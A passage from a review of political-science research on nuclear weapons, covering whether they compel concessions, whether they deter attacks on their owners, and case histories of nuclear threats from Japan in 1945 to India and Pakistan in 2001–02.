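Downes and Glaser object that three of the four cases concern concessions from allies, not adversaries, and that the American opening to China has many other possible explanations. They also say that Anderson and colleagues give no direct evidence that China's bomb influenced the decision. That last criticism is fair for the decision on Taiwan, since Nixon's article and diary show only that he had the danger in mind.

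The count of three needs some correction. South Africa gained almost nothing from its ally, and Anderson and colleagues present it as a case where the effect should be absent. They also claim that Israel won a concession from an adversary, the peace with Egypt. Their evidence is that the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, reportedly hinted in talks with Israeli ministers at the importance of Israel's weapons, and that Ezer Weizman, then Israel's defence minister, recalled similar remarks by other Egyptian officials. This is second-hand testimony from the side that had the weapons. Israel also gave back the Sinai Peninsula in return for the peace.

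Help from an ally is still a gain, and success rates for threats against adversaries leave it out. But such help isn't evidence that nuclear weapons can make an enemy give something up. The United States cared about Israel's survival and could make an Israeli nuclear strike less likely by sending tanks and aircraft, whereas an adversary that sends arms or gives up land makes its own position worse.

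Downes and Glaser also doubt that targets make many concessions in anticipation of a nuclear threat. A target would not expect such a threat over a minor issue, because of the strong norm against nuclear use. Concessions over major issues would be easy to see, and Downes and Glaser know of none. A target also has good reason to wait, since the threat may never come and the target can still give way if it does.

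The argument for waiting is strong if the only danger is a deliberate threat, but weaker if the crisis could get out of control. Downes and Glaser allow for this exception in severe crises and conventional wars. Waiting also means giving way in public, which is more humiliating than quietly changing policy. A series of small concessions over many years would also be much harder to spot than a single large one.

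### Status, and who holds what

A wider comparison gives general compellence some support. Gartzke and Jo (2009), in *Bargaining, Nuclear Proliferation, and Interstate Disputes*, found that nuclear weapons increase a state's diplomatic status without much affecting whether it fights. States often build nuclear weapons when they already have dangerous enemies, so a simple comparison would make the weapons seem to cause conflicts that had other causes. To avoid this, Gartzke and Jo used instrumental variables, which are factors that affect whether a state builds the weapons but should have no other effect on whether it fights.

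This result fits the bargaining theory of war. If other states see that a country has become more powerful and adjust their dealings with it, its influence can grow without more fighting. But the finding is based on diplomatic recognition as the measure of status, and granting recognition is a much smaller concession than giving up territory.

FORRT's online atlas of replications lists one later check of *Bargaining, Nuclear Proliferation, and Interstate Disputes*. In 2020, Fox and colleagues reran its analysis of recognition with the original data and code and got exactly the same estimate, 0.168 with a standard error of 0.033. An estimate five times its standard error is unlikely to be due to chance if the model is right. Their check confirms the calculation, but they did not test whether the result holds under different assumptions, including the one about the instruments.

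To settle the matter, researchers would need to compare what each state held before and after it acquired nuclear weapons. They would have to include territory, military aid, foreign bases, treaty terms and claims that rivals had dropped, whether or not anyone had made a threat. They would then compare the changes with those in similar states that never built the weapons. They would also have to measure from when other governments learned of the arsenal, which is hard to date for Israel and South Africa.

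Nobody has a good way to measure all these benefits on a common scale, and the blog contributor suspected that the question could not be answered without one. Sechser and Fuhrmann's sceptical findings on territorial disputes come closest to the right comparison, since land is easier to measure than influence and some of the disputes began before one side had nuclear weapons and continued afterwards. The findings do not cover aid, recognition or claims that a neighbour was too cautious to raise. Only ten states have ever built nuclear weapons, and most of them were also fighting wars, changing allies or growing richer at about the same time.

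## Evidence that nuclear weapons protect their owners from attack

States without nuclear weapons have often fought states that have them, but nobody has ever conquered a nuclear-armed state. Avey's *Tempting Fate* cites a widely used list of conflicts that includes 16 wars between a nuclear-armed state and a non-nuclear one from 1945 to 2010, almost as many as the 19 in which neither side had nuclear weapons. Nuclear and non-nuclear states also had hundreds of smaller military disputes with each other.

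Some of the 16 wars were not failures of deterrence, because the nuclear-armed state was the one demanding a change, as the United States was when Serbia defied it in 1999. But Avey writes that the non-nuclear state often started the confrontation.

The totals also understate how often nuclear-armed states fight. A world of 190 states, eight of them nuclear, contains 1,456 pairs in which only one side has nuclear weapons and 16,471 in which neither does. At those numbers, pairs with one nuclear-armed side would have fought nearly ten times as often as pairs with none. This doesn't mean that nuclear weapons attract attackers, because their owners include the strongest states, which have interests and enemies in many regions, while most other pairs, such as Paraguay and Mongolia, have nothing to fight about. Any estimate of how well the weapons protect their owners has to allow for this difference.

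### What the attackers wanted

The best-known challenges to nuclear-armed states mostly concerned territory outside their undisputed borders.

| Challenge | What was at stake | Was the owner's survival in question? |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet blockade of Berlin, 1948–49 | Western control of part of a city in occupied Germany | No |
| Chinese attack on American forces, 1950 | The outcome of the Korean War | No, though China attacked American troops directly |
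| Fighting between China and the Soviet Union, 1969 | A disputed border | No |
| Egyptian and Syrian attack on Israel, 1973 | Land that Israel had taken in 1967 | Uncertain, but Egypt's aims were limited |
| Argentine invasion of the Falklands, 1982 | British-held islands in the South Atlantic | No |
| Fighting between India and Pakistan at Kargil, 1999 | Disputed ground in Kashmir | No |

Avey counts at most two conventional wars fought directly between nuclear-armed states, the 1969 border conflict between China and the Soviet Union and the 1999 Kargil War between India and Pakistan. Avey considers both wars minor.

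The hardest case to classify is the attack of 1973, when Egypt and Syria launched a massive assault on the Israeli army. Israel had fought to take the Sinai Peninsula in 1967 and again to keep it in 1969–70, so Egypt almost certainly knew that Israel cared about the land. But Egypt could still doubt that Israel would use nuclear weapons over it. During the war, Egypt told the United States what it was planning, because it believed that Washington could restrain Israel and because it needed American involvement to get what it wanted. Egypt also had the support of the Soviet Union, which proposed to intervene when Israel trapped Egypt's Third Army. Avey thinks the Soviets would probably have intervened if Israel had used nuclear weapons.

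Avey reports some evidence that Israeli leaders carried out checks on their nuclear weapons during the war to draw in more American help. If so, Israel still hoped to benefit from weapons that had failed to prevent a large attack. Israel may also have feared for its survival even if Egypt didn't intend to threaten it, since a country under attack can't be sure where its enemy will stop.

Limited attacks on nuclear-armed states have continued. Iran fired missiles at Israel in 2024 and 2025, India and Pakistan fought again in May 2025, and Ukraine has attacked Russian territory during their war. Missiles fired at a country's own territory are a more direct challenge than the invasion of a distant island, but missiles alone cannot occupy the country.

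### Staying below the threshold

Avey argues that non-nuclear states take these risks because they can see when nuclear use would be a bad choice for their opponent. Besides the drawbacks that Sechser and Fuhrmann list, such as sanctions and isolation, nuclear use could harm allies and bring other countries into the war. The benefits depend on how much danger the nuclear-armed state is in and whether its conventional forces can deal with it. An attacker can therefore try to keep the drawbacks greater than the benefits by limiting what it tries to take or by involving outside powers that would object to a nuclear strike.

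The military benefits of using nuclear weapons can be surprisingly small. When the American defence secretary, Dick Cheney, asked about nuclear options against Iraqi forces in 1990, he was reportedly told it would take 17 tactical nuclear weapons to do significant damage to one Iraqi unit. Colin Powell, then the most senior American military officer, later wrote that this removed any doubt he had that such weapons were impractical on the battlefield.

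If a nuclear-armed state would lose 5 by giving up an island, 90 to an attacker, and 100 in a disaster, the formula for critical risk implies that it should accept up to a 5% risk of disaster to keep the island and up to a 90% risk to stop the attacker.

Avey therefore predicts, counterintuitively, that wars between nuclear and non-nuclear states should mostly occur when the non-nuclear side is much weaker in conventional forces. A non-nuclear state with a strong army has to be careful, because it could threaten the nuclear-armed state's survival and leave that state few alternatives to nuclear weapons. In 1948 the Soviet Union had a strong army but no nuclear weapons, and it blockaded Berlin instead of attacking the Western troops there. A weak state can fight harder without bringing its opponent close to considering a nuclear strike. Avey reports that the record fits this prediction.

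Other scholars give more weight to a moral norm. Nina Tannenwald argues that nuclear threats against non-nuclear states are no longer credible because of the taboo against nuclear use. Avey accepts that the norm matters, partly because attackers expect other countries to punish anyone who breaks it. But leaders who relied on the norm alone would have little reason to worry about their opponent's arsenal or to become more careful as their own armies grew stronger. In Avey's case studies, leaders of non-nuclear states often did take the arsenal into account.

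Avey's evidence is better for explaining how limited wars happen than for measuring how many wars nuclear weapons prevent. His cases are all disputes that had already begun, so they leave out states that wanted to challenge a nuclear-armed opponent but did nothing. The attackers were also weak, so their limited aims are poor evidence of deterrence. A country with a small army would not have conquered a much stronger one even if neither had nuclear weapons. Restraint by a strong state, such as the Soviet Union in 1948, is better evidence, but there are few such cases.

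### Statistical studies of war and nuclear weapons

The best-known statistical result supporting a nuclear peace was almost certainly far too large. *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus, 2009) compared pairs of states and found that military disputes and war were more likely when only one side had nuclear weapons. It also found that the odds of war fell steeply when both sides had them, although smaller conflicts still seemed possible. This pattern is known as the stability–instability paradox. Two states that both fear nuclear war may feel safer fighting at a lower level, because each expects the other not to use its nuclear weapons.

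Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, say that earlier work implied that two nuclear-armed states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. They reproduced the published results of a 2009 analysis using its author's data and code. But in a blog post (Bell and Miller 2013), they say they found a computational error that had exaggerated the deterrent effect by a factor of several million. Using methods they considered more appropriate, they found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were not significantly less likely than other pairs to fight wars. These states were also not significantly more or less likely to fight at a low level, which counts against the stability–instability paradox.

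The historical record is too small for anyone to have measured an effect of 2.7 million. Ten states have ever had nuclear weapons, so there are at most 45 pairs. Even if all ten had been nuclear-armed for 80 years, that would give only 3,600 years of observations. With no wars in any of those years, the true risk for each pair could still have been as high as one war in 1,200 years, at the usual 95% confidence level.

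The same shortage of data limits Bell and Miller's conclusion, since a study with so few pairs and wars could easily miss a large effect. Bell and Miller say nuclear weapons may still deter certain kinds of war, such as wars of conquest.

Bell and Miller found more low-level conflict, but not more war, when only one side had nuclear weapons. They think the extra conflict arises because states that acquire the weapons expand their interests and get into disputes with new opponents. They found little evidence that these states use their arsenals as cover for attacking stronger enemies they would previously have left alone. Under either explanation, the extra conflict would come from the nuclear-armed state's own behaviour, so it would tell us little about how well the weapons protect that state.

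That finding is also in doubt. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* shows that it depends heavily on including every pair of states and on a statistical model that pools them. The finding was less robust under methods that allow for differences between pairs, while the evidence for deterrence held up better.

Beardsley and Asal's *Nuclear Weapons as Shields* (2009) comes closer to testing whether the weapons protect their owners. It covers all international crises from 1945 to 2000, allows for two possible selection effects, and finds that opponents of nuclear-armed states were more restrained in using violence. But the weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred. This fits the individual cases, where opponents were willing to challenge a nuclear-armed state but careful about how far they went.

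States seem to gain protection from having nuclear weapons, but not from working towards them. Beardsley and Asal found that states with nuclear weapons programmes were more prone to crises. Sobek, Foster and Robison likewise conclude in *Conventional Wisdom?* (2012) that possessing nuclear weapons brings many benefits but that the path to them is often violent. A state known to be building a weapon gives its enemies a reason to act before it finishes.

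Fewer direct wars may not mean less conflict. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, argue that earlier studies gave mixed results because they overlooked indirect conflict, in which states fight through others. They found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were significantly more likely to engage in it. So even if nuclear weapons protect a state's own territory, its rivals may still harm it elsewhere.

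### How a state plans to use its weapons

Protection may also depend on what the owner is prepared to do with its arsenal. According to Bell and Miller, the political scientist Vipin Narang argues convincingly that nuclear forces deter conventional attacks only if a state arranges them specifically for that purpose.

Pakistan is the main example. Its army is weaker than India's. Avey, drawing on Narang, describes a Pakistani plan to use nuclear weapons first if a large Indian force advanced through the exposed deserts and plains of Sindh and Punjab. Narang calls this an asymmetric escalation posture. An invasion on that scale could endanger Pakistan itself, so the threat is easier to believe than one made over a few border posts.

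A state can also prepare or threaten a nuclear detonation to make a more powerful ally intervene, as some Israeli leaders may have been trying to do in 1973. Narang points out that outside help is never certain, so an attacker may hope to take what it wants before it arrives. This approach is therefore a poor defence against a quick, limited attack.

A state can try to use nuclear threats to deter smaller attacks too, but the methods are dangerous. Avey's examples include moving weapons closer to the front, letting commanders decide when to launch them, and building weapons that leaders would be more willing to use. These measures might deter more attacks, but they could also make a nuclear strike more likely in a crisis that would otherwise have stayed small.

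Having more warheads than a rival doesn't seem to add much protection. Suh (2023) studied pairs of nuclear-armed states, using new data on their arsenals, in *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises*. He found that a state with a superior arsenal was no less likely to face a crisis started by its nuclear-armed opponent. If warheads discouraged challenges in proportion to their number, we should expect to see the effect here, since governments can compare arsenals before starting a crisis.

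### Comparing success rates

Deterrent threats succeeded 59% of the time in Huth and Russett's revised list of crises, as Fearon reports it, while compellent threats succeeded 41% of the time, according to Sechser. These figures are the closest thing to a direct comparison.

| Kind of threat | Cases | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrent, as counted by Huth and Russett | 58 | 34 | 59% |
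| Deterrent, as counted by Lebow and Stein | 10 | at most 2 | at most 20% |
| Compellent, all challengers | 210 | 87 | 41% |
| Compellent, only the challenger has nuclear weapons | 33 | 6 | 18% |
| Compellent, all other threats | 177 | 81 | 46% |

(Sechser's 41% is higher than the success rates in his later work with Fuhrmann, which leave out cases where the challenger had to use force and count each challenger in a joint threat separately.)

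If deterrent and compellent threats succeeded equally often, a gap as large as 59% to 41% would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. But the choice of cases affects the result far more than chance does. Using Lebow and Stein's count, deterrence looks much harder than compellence.

Huth and Russett judged whether each side was serious from its public statements and troop movements, while Lebow and Stein wanted documents and other historical evidence. By that standard, Lebow and Stein found only one clear success, an American threat that kept Turkey from invading Cyprus in 1964. Huth and Russett replied that even this case did not qualify, because the United States had threatened to suspend economic aid but had not threatened to use force.

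The comparison is also between a difficult kind of deterrence and compellence in general. Huth and Russett's list contains only threats to protect another state in a crisis. It leaves out states' standing threats to defend themselves, which are easier to believe. The list also misses some failures. *What Makes Deterrence Work?* (Huth and Russett 1984), the original version of the study, left out the Argentine invasion of the Falklands because Britain had not made an open deterrent threat beforehand.

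Some outcomes also fall between success and failure. *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence* presented a later dataset, covering deterrence from 1895 to 1985, that added compromise as a middle category. Sechser records partial compliance separately but counts it as failure in the 41% figure. Researchers could therefore classify a defender that gives up part of what it was protecting differently from a challenger that gets part of what it demanded.

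Even accurate success rates would not measure how much difference the threats made. Suppose half of the would-be attackers would have held back without any threat, while only 5% of targets would have given up what the challenger wanted without one. Deterrent threats would then have raised the success rate from 50% to 59%, and compellent threats from 5% to 41%, so compellent threats would have had the larger effect despite succeeding less often. The 50% and 5% figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Huth and Russett acknowledged that no one can say definitively why an attacker held back, but they were satisfied that the defender's threat was largely responsible in their successful cases.

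Huth and Russett's original study also did not find that nuclear weapons helped. In its 54 cases from 1900 to 1980, deterrence succeeded more often when the defender had close economic and political ties with the state under threat, and when the local military balance favoured the defender. Success was not consistently associated with the defender's possession of nuclear weapons or with the overall strategic balance. A later statistical test by Signorino and Tarar (2006), *A Unified Theory and Test of Extended Immediate Deterrence*, suggests instead that nuclear weapons influence both the attacker's decision and the defender's. Avey also cites a finding by Sechser and Fuhrmann that an alliance with a nuclear-armed state helps protect a country from challengers. All of this evidence concerns the protection of allies, so none of it directly tests whether nuclear weapons protect the state that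 owns them.

### Other reasons for a long peace

Nuclear-armed states may have avoided major wars with one another for reasons that have little to do with nuclear weapons. Bell and Miller point out that a conventional war between great powers would be extremely destructive anyway, and that most nuclear-armed states are far apart. Britain and China, for example, have no shared border to dispute.

Many specialists still think the weapons play a part. *Just Like Yesterday?*, a review of four books by critics of the theory of the nuclear revolution, finds that these critics all accept that major war between nuclear-armed states has become less likely. The theory holds that once both sides can retaliate after a first strike, neither can win a nuclear war, so they should have much less reason to compete. The critics show that states kept competing, building weapons and seeking allies. Their agreement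 about major war is some evidence, because they had good reason to dispute that part of the theory too, but they are judging from the same short history.

The protection may vary. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that a small arsenal can deter an attack in peacetime but become a target once a war has started, because the enemy then has a strong reason to destroy it before anyone can use it. They say the Soviet Union was in this position in the 1950s.

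The strongest claim is that nuclear weapons prevent conquest. No state has been conquered while it had them, but the record is short, since the ten states that have built them have owned them for a combined total of roughly 500 years. If each state would otherwise have had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being conquered in any year, there would be about a 60% chance of seeing no conquests even if the weapons did nothing. If the yearly chance had been 1 in 200, that figure would fall to about 8%, and the lack of conquests would be much stronger evidence that the weapons work.

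The right figure depends on how many of these states had an enemy that was able and willing to conquer them. The United States would have been safe from conquest even without nuclear weapons, so its decades of safety add almost nothing to the evidence. Israel and Pakistan are more informative because both have fought wars with hostile neighbours. But Israel also survived such a war in 1948, long before it had nuclear weapons.

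## Case histories of nuclear threats, 1945 to 2002

Downes and Glaser count only about ten cases since 1945 in which a state backed a demand for change with a nuclear threat, and perhaps three of those threats worked. They define nuclear compellent threats strictly. Of the 50 compellent threats by nuclear-armed states that they count in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data, only six qualify.

| Date | Challenger | Target | Demand | Did the threat work? |
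|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1945 | United States | Japan | Surrender unconditionally | Plausibly |
| November 1956 | Soviet Union | Britain and France | Withdraw from the Suez Canal region | No, they left for other reasons |
| 1958 | Soviet Union | United States, Britain and France | Leave West Berlin | No |
| 1961 | Soviet Union | United States, Britain and France | Leave West Berlin | No |
| October 1962 | United States | Soviet Union | Remove missiles from Cuba | Plausibly, in return for concessions |
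| June 1969 | Soviet Union | China | Return to border talks | No |
| August 1969 | Soviet Union | China | Return to border talks | Plausibly |
| October 1969 | United States | Soviet Union and North Vietnam | End the Vietnam War | No |
| October 1973 | United States | Egypt | Drop a request for American and Soviet troops | No, Egypt complied for other reasons |
| 2001–02 | India | Pakistan | Stop supporting militants and hand over 20 suspects | No, apart from brief, minor concessions |

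These counts come from the 2024 working paper. *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (Downes and Glaser 2026), the version published in *Security Studies*, makes the same argument, but its abstract doesn't give the number of threats or successes.

Other counts are higher because they include deterrent threats. Trager and colleagues report 19 overt nuclear threats, the same as the number of case studies in Sechser and Fuhrmann's book. Downes and Glaser would keep only about half a dozen of those 19, because they think the rest were deterrent threats or involved no nuclear compellence. They also list 20 well-known crises that they left out of their own count, and they classify the threat in 11 of them as deterrent.

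### How a target comes to face a nuclear threat

Downes and Glaser expect a nuclear threat to be more believable if the challenger has a lot at stake, cares more than the target does, and would suffer less in a nuclear war. It should also help if the challenger isn't much bothered by the norm against nuclear use and has no easy conventional way to get what it wants. A state that can easily send troops has little reason to use a nuclear weapon instead, so a strong army may make a nuclear threat less believable, even though it usually helps.

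These factors may still not predict who wins, because of the selection effect Fearon described. A target that knows about the challenger's arsenal and stays in the crisis anyway is probably determined enough to offset the challenger's advantage in weapons. Downes and Glaser expect some of these threats to succeed and others to fail, depending on what each side does during the crisis to show how much it cares.

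A challenger with a large nuclear advantage should be more likely to succeed when its threat surprises the target, either because the target didn't know about the challenger's nuclear weapons or because it had almost completely discounted them. If the two arsenals are about equal, a surprise threat can still show the target that the challenger cares more than the target had thought.

Downes and Glaser classify the threats over Japan, Suez and Egypt as surprises and the one over Cuba as a mixture. The other six arose in crises that the target had chosen to enter or stay in. This theory explains why the side with more warheads does not always win. But its prediction for those six crises is hard to refute, because almost any combination of successes and failures would fit it.

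### Japan, 1945

On 26 July 1945, the Allies demanded in the Potsdam Declaration that Japan surrender unconditionally or face "prompt and utter destruction". They did not mention the atomic bomb, which Japan's leaders did not know existed. On 6 August the United States dropped one on Hiroshima, killing at least 70,000 people in the initial blast. President Truman then warned Japan to accept the terms or expect "a rain of ruin from the air". A second bomb killed another 35,000 people in Nagasaki on 9 August, and Japan accepted the terms on 15 August.

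Downes and Glaser count Truman's warning as the nuclear threat because he demanded surrender and threatened further attacks of the same kind if Japan refused. The warning fits Schelling's description of compellence as harm that continues until the target yields.

The rival explanation is that Japan surrendered because the Soviet Union entered the war. Soviet forces invaded Manchuria on 9 August, the same day as the Nagasaki bombing. Japan had hoped that Moscow would help it negotiate better terms, and the invasion ended that hope. The atomic bombings and the invasion all came within three days, so the timing of the surrender cannot show whether the bombs or the invasion mattered more.

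Japanese leaders believed the American threat. According to the historian Tsuyoshi Hasegawa, most of the cabinet knew by the day after Hiroshima that many more bombs might follow unless Japan surrendered. But the cabinet stayed divided until Emperor Hirohito intervened in favour of accepting the terms. His ministers obeyed out of deference, since he had no actual authority to make them. Downes and Glaser conclude that the bombs played at least a significant role, though they think it may be impossible to determine whether the bombs or the Soviet invasion influenced him more. Their conclusion is reasonable, but the bombs might still not have been enough without the invasion.

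Even if the atomic bombs alone caused Japan's surrender, the case is a poor guide to later nuclear threats. The United States had just used the weapon, so its willingness to do so was not in doubt. Japan could not retaliate in kind, and no norm against nuclear use yet existed. The alternative for the United States was an invasion likely to bring heavy casualties. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear threats usually fail because the threatening country has little at stake and would suffer serious consequences for using the weapon, but neither condition applied to the United States in August 1945.

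### Cuba, 1962

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, thought he could get nuclear missiles into Cuba and make them operational before the United States noticed, so he didn't expect to start a nuclear crisis. On 22 October 1962, President Kennedy publicly demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles. He ordered a naval blockade, prepared to attack the island and twice raised the alert level of American nuclear forces.

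According to the historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, Khrushchev was convinced by the morning of 25 October that he could not keep the missiles in Cuba without a war that would devastate the Soviet Union. He decided to offer to remove them if the United States promised not to invade Cuba.

Downes and Glaser list the move to DEFCON 2, the second-highest American alert level, on the night of 24 October as the nuclear threat. They acknowledge that news of it reached Moscow too late to affect Khrushchev's decision to withdraw the missiles. He feared an American invasion of Cuba, which he thought would turn into a nuclear war. But the alert may have affected what he asked for in return. After hearing about it, he sent a letter asking only for a promise not to invade. When no attack came, he sent another letter that also asked the United States to remove its Jupiter missiles from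 Turkey.

Kennedy agreed to both of Khrushchev's demands. He publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey, through a private meeting between his brother Robert and the Soviet ambassador. Kennedy had told his advisers that any rational man would see the exchange as "a very fair trade". The Jupiters were obsolete, and the administration had already been thinking about removing them. But his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned that allies would lose faith in American protection if Washington seemed to trade away Turkey's defence. Kennedy did not tell his vice president about the deal, and administration officials kept it secret for decades.

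The trade makes it hard to say how much the threat achieved. In the formula for critical risk, a concession makes yielding less bad for the target, so the target should yield sooner. Suppose that, compared with winning, yielding would leave the Soviet Union 20 units worse off and a nuclear war would leave it 200 units worse off. It would accept up to a 10% risk of war before yielding. If the American concessions were worth 12 units, yielding would leave it only 8 units worse off, and it would accept at most a 4% risk. The danger of war and the concessions could both have been necessary to make it yield.

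Kroenig considers the Cuban missile crisis evidence that nuclear superiority matters. He cites C. Douglas Dillon, the treasury secretary, who said that American nuclear preponderance "made the Russians back off". Preble and Ruiz (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, a Stimson Center report, object that Dillon did not know about the trade of American missiles in Turkey for the Soviet missiles in Cuba. They give more weight to Kennedy, who said during the crisis that the Soviets already had "enough to blow us up now anyway". Kennedy later told his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, that the missiles in Cuba alone would have been "a substantial deterrent to me".

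McNamara, Bundy and four other former officials also denied in 1982 that nuclear superiority had driven their decisions. Kroenig discounts their account because they were Democrats criticising President Reagan's military build-up. Preble and Ruiz answer that he doesn't apply the same standard to Dillon, the only Republican of the group. The complaint is fair, but none of these Americans could know what motivated Khrushchev. Kennedy's remarks are good evidence that a huge arsenal did not make him feel safe, but Khrushchev may have been even more frightened.

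How to interpret the case also depends on which side is considered the challenger. Kyle Beardsley, in his review for Trager and colleagues, points out that the Soviet Union could be treated as the challenger, in which case it successfully pressed the United States to remove the Jupiters and leave Cuba alone. Khrushchev made a similar claim in a note on a letter to Fidel Castro, writing that the operation had achieved its goal because the Americans had promised not to invade, though he had an obvious reason to tell an angry ally that the retreat was a victory. Downes and Glaser conclude that fear of nuclear war compelled both leaders to make concessions.

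Some of the danger could have led to nuclear war without giving either leader any leverage, because brinkmanship works only if the other side sees the risk. On 27 October, American ships dropped depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface. By Preble and Ruiz's account, its captain thought the war had started and ordered the launch of a nuclear torpedo, and only the refusal of a senior officer on board, Vasili Arkhipov, prevented it.

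### China, 1969

On 2 March 1969, Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri River, and killed about 30 soldiers. The Soviet Union at first threatened nuclear retaliation to deter further attacks. When China ignored Soviet offers to resume border talks, the Soviet Union began using nuclear threats to demand them.

In June 1969, nuclear-capable Soviet bombers practised attacks on mock-ups of Chinese nuclear sites. Mao Zedong didn't think Soviet leaders cared much about the border, and he turned down a Soviet proposal for high-level meetings in July. In August, Soviet officials began asking other governments how they would react to a strike on China's nuclear sites. One of these officials, a KGB officer, asked a State Department analyst over lunch in Washington.

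The head of the CIA told reporters about these inquiries on 27 August. That same day, the Chinese Communist Party put Premier Zhou Enlai in charge of a group to organise the evacuation of people and industry from the big cities. Zhou met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Beijing airport on 11 September, but China still insisted that Moscow first admit that the border was based on "unequal treaties". On 7 October, China dropped this condition and agreed to negotiate.

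Chinese leaders almost certainly feared an attack. They had air-raid shelters dug and eventually left Beijing. On 18 October they put China's nuclear forces on full alert, the only time China has done so. This was 11 days after they had agreed to talks, so complying had not reassured them. They suspected that the plane bringing the Soviet negotiators might be carrying nuclear weapons.

Scholars disagree about whether to call this a success:

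| Scholars | Did the threat work? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Kroenig | Yes | China backed down in the face of a credible threat from a superior nuclear power |
| Downes and Glaser | Yes, in August but not in June | The Soviet Union demanded talks and got them |
| Sechser and Fuhrmann | At best a "feeble" success | China gave up nothing in the talks |
| Preble and Ruiz | No | China was afraid but did not submit |

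The talks were worth little to Moscow. They dragged on for years, and the two countries did not definitively settle the border until after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Downes and Glaser reply that the Soviet threats stopped in October 1969, so China's later refusals to concede don't show that the threats failed. They are right that the threats worked, but the threats won little, as Sechser and Fuhrmann argue. Preble and Ruiz go too far when they write that the Soviets got only what China was already inclined to give. By their own account, China had resisted talks, so agreeing to them was the concession.

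The small size of the demand probably helped. Soviet officers did not think they could bomb China into submission. Nikolai Ogarkov, who later became chief of the general staff, argued that a few nuclear weapons would hardly destroy a country of that size and that the Chinese would fight on relentlessly. A demand for territory would have given China much more reason to call the bluff.

Hyun-Binn Cho offers a rival explanation. During the crisis, Romanian diplomats told Beijing that President Nixon wanted better relations with China, and some Chinese advisers thought that talking to Moscow would help achieve this. Downes and Glaser point out that Cho has no direct evidence from Mao or his inner circle and that the Chinese notes of the key meeting with the Romanians do not mention Nixon's message. Cho also accepts that the August threat had an immediate effect. The threat therefore seems the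 better explanation, though the prospect of better relations with the United States may have made talks easier to accept.

Neither explanation gives much support to the idea that nuclear superiority alone can compel an opponent. The Soviet Union had been just as superior in March, when China attacked, and in June, when Mao ignored the bombers. In August, however, Chinese leaders came to believe that Moscow might really strike.

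The case fits Downes and Glaser's categories less neatly than they suggest. They call it the best example of a crisis that the target chose to enter. But they also write that Mao saw almost no chance of nuclear escalation when he ordered the ambush, which sounds like their definition of surprise. If the June threat was a surprise, a large nuclear advantage should have helped it succeed, but it failed. By August, at least, Mao had had several months of warning.

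### The threats that failed

In late October 1956, Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt after it nationalised the Suez Canal. On 5 November, the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, wrote to the British and French governments demanding that they stop and asking how Britain would fare against a stronger state with "rocket weapons". Britain and France soon called off the attack, and Sechser's dataset counts the threat as a success. But the Soviet Union had little at stake in Egypt and no means of hitting Britain or France with nuclear weapons. Soviet records suggest that it was bluffing, and almost all scholars attribute the withdrawal to economic pressure from the United States.

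In 1958 and again in 1961, Khrushchev demanded that Western forces leave West Berlin. In 1958 the Soviet Union tested more than 20 nuclear weapons in three months and put nuclear missiles in East Germany, and in 1961 it tested about 50 more weapons. Its leaders spoke only of retaliating if the West used nuclear weapons first. Downes and Glaser still count both demands as compellent threats, because Moscow was trying to make starting a nuclear war the West's best alternative to leaving. The United States had far more nuclear weapons and refused to move. Khrushchev kept extending his deadlines and finally dropped them, which gave the Americans good reason to doubt that he would act.

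Nixon's threat in October 1969 was so badly designed that it provides almost no evidence of whether such threats work. He had secretly written to the North Vietnamese leader, Ho Chi Minh, threatening "measures of great consequence and force" unless peace talks made progress by 1 November. When Ho rebuffed him, Nixon put American nuclear forces on alert for more than two weeks, hoping the Soviets would press Hanoi to settle. Nuclear-armed bombers circled over the polar ice cap.

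Historians call Nixon's alert the "madman" alert, after the idea that a leader who seems irrational is more frightening. The alert was too limited to look serious because the American public was not supposed to notice it. Nixon also did not clearly connect it to Vietnam, so the Soviets had to guess at its purpose and could easily have thought it was about their own crisis with China. A target can't comply with a threat if it does not know what is being demanded.

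Nixon's 1973 note to Egypt barely qualifies as a nuclear threat. Near the end of Egypt's war with Israel, President Anwar Sadat asked the United States and the Soviet Union to send troops together. Nixon refused and asked Sadat to consider what would happen to Egypt if the two nuclear powers confronted each other there. Sadat dropped the request, but he gave up little by doing so, since he could still seek a ceasefire in other ways. According to a second-hand account by a Soviet official, Sadat dismissed the American nuclear alert at the time as "cheap blackmail".

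That alert was meant to keep Soviet troops out of the war, so Downes and Glaser classify it as deterrence. Kroenig counts the episode as an American success, partly because Soviet troops stayed out and partly because Washington persuaded Israel to observe the ceasefire. Preble and Ruiz reply that both superpowers had ordinary diplomatic and military reasons for what they did. Even if Kroenig is right, the nuclear part of the success was mostly deterrence.

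India threatened Pakistan after an attack on the Indian parliament in December 2001. It demanded that Pakistan end its support for cross-border terrorism and hand over 20 wanted men. It sent 800,000 troops to the border, moved nuclear-capable missiles closer and tested another. But the troops stayed there for months without attacking, and Indian officials talked about nuclear weapons only as retaliation for a Pakistani strike. Pakistan also had nuclear weapons and had prepared to use them against an invasion. Its president, Pervez Musharraf, made some superficial promises and soon broke them.

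These failures have different causes, so they do not all support the same theory. The Soviet Union lacked the means to carry out its threat in 1956 and probably lacked the will to do so over Berlin. Nixon's target couldn't tell what he was asking for. India faced an opponent that could retaliate. Only the Soviet threat of June 1969 clearly combined a large nuclear advantage with a demand that the target understood, and it failed because Mao did not think Moscow cared enough to act.

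### Why Korea is not on the list

President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, later said that nuclear threats had been instrumental in ending the Korean War in 1953. If so, Korea would be one of the most important successes on record, because China accepted terms for ending a war it had fought against the United States for nearly three years.

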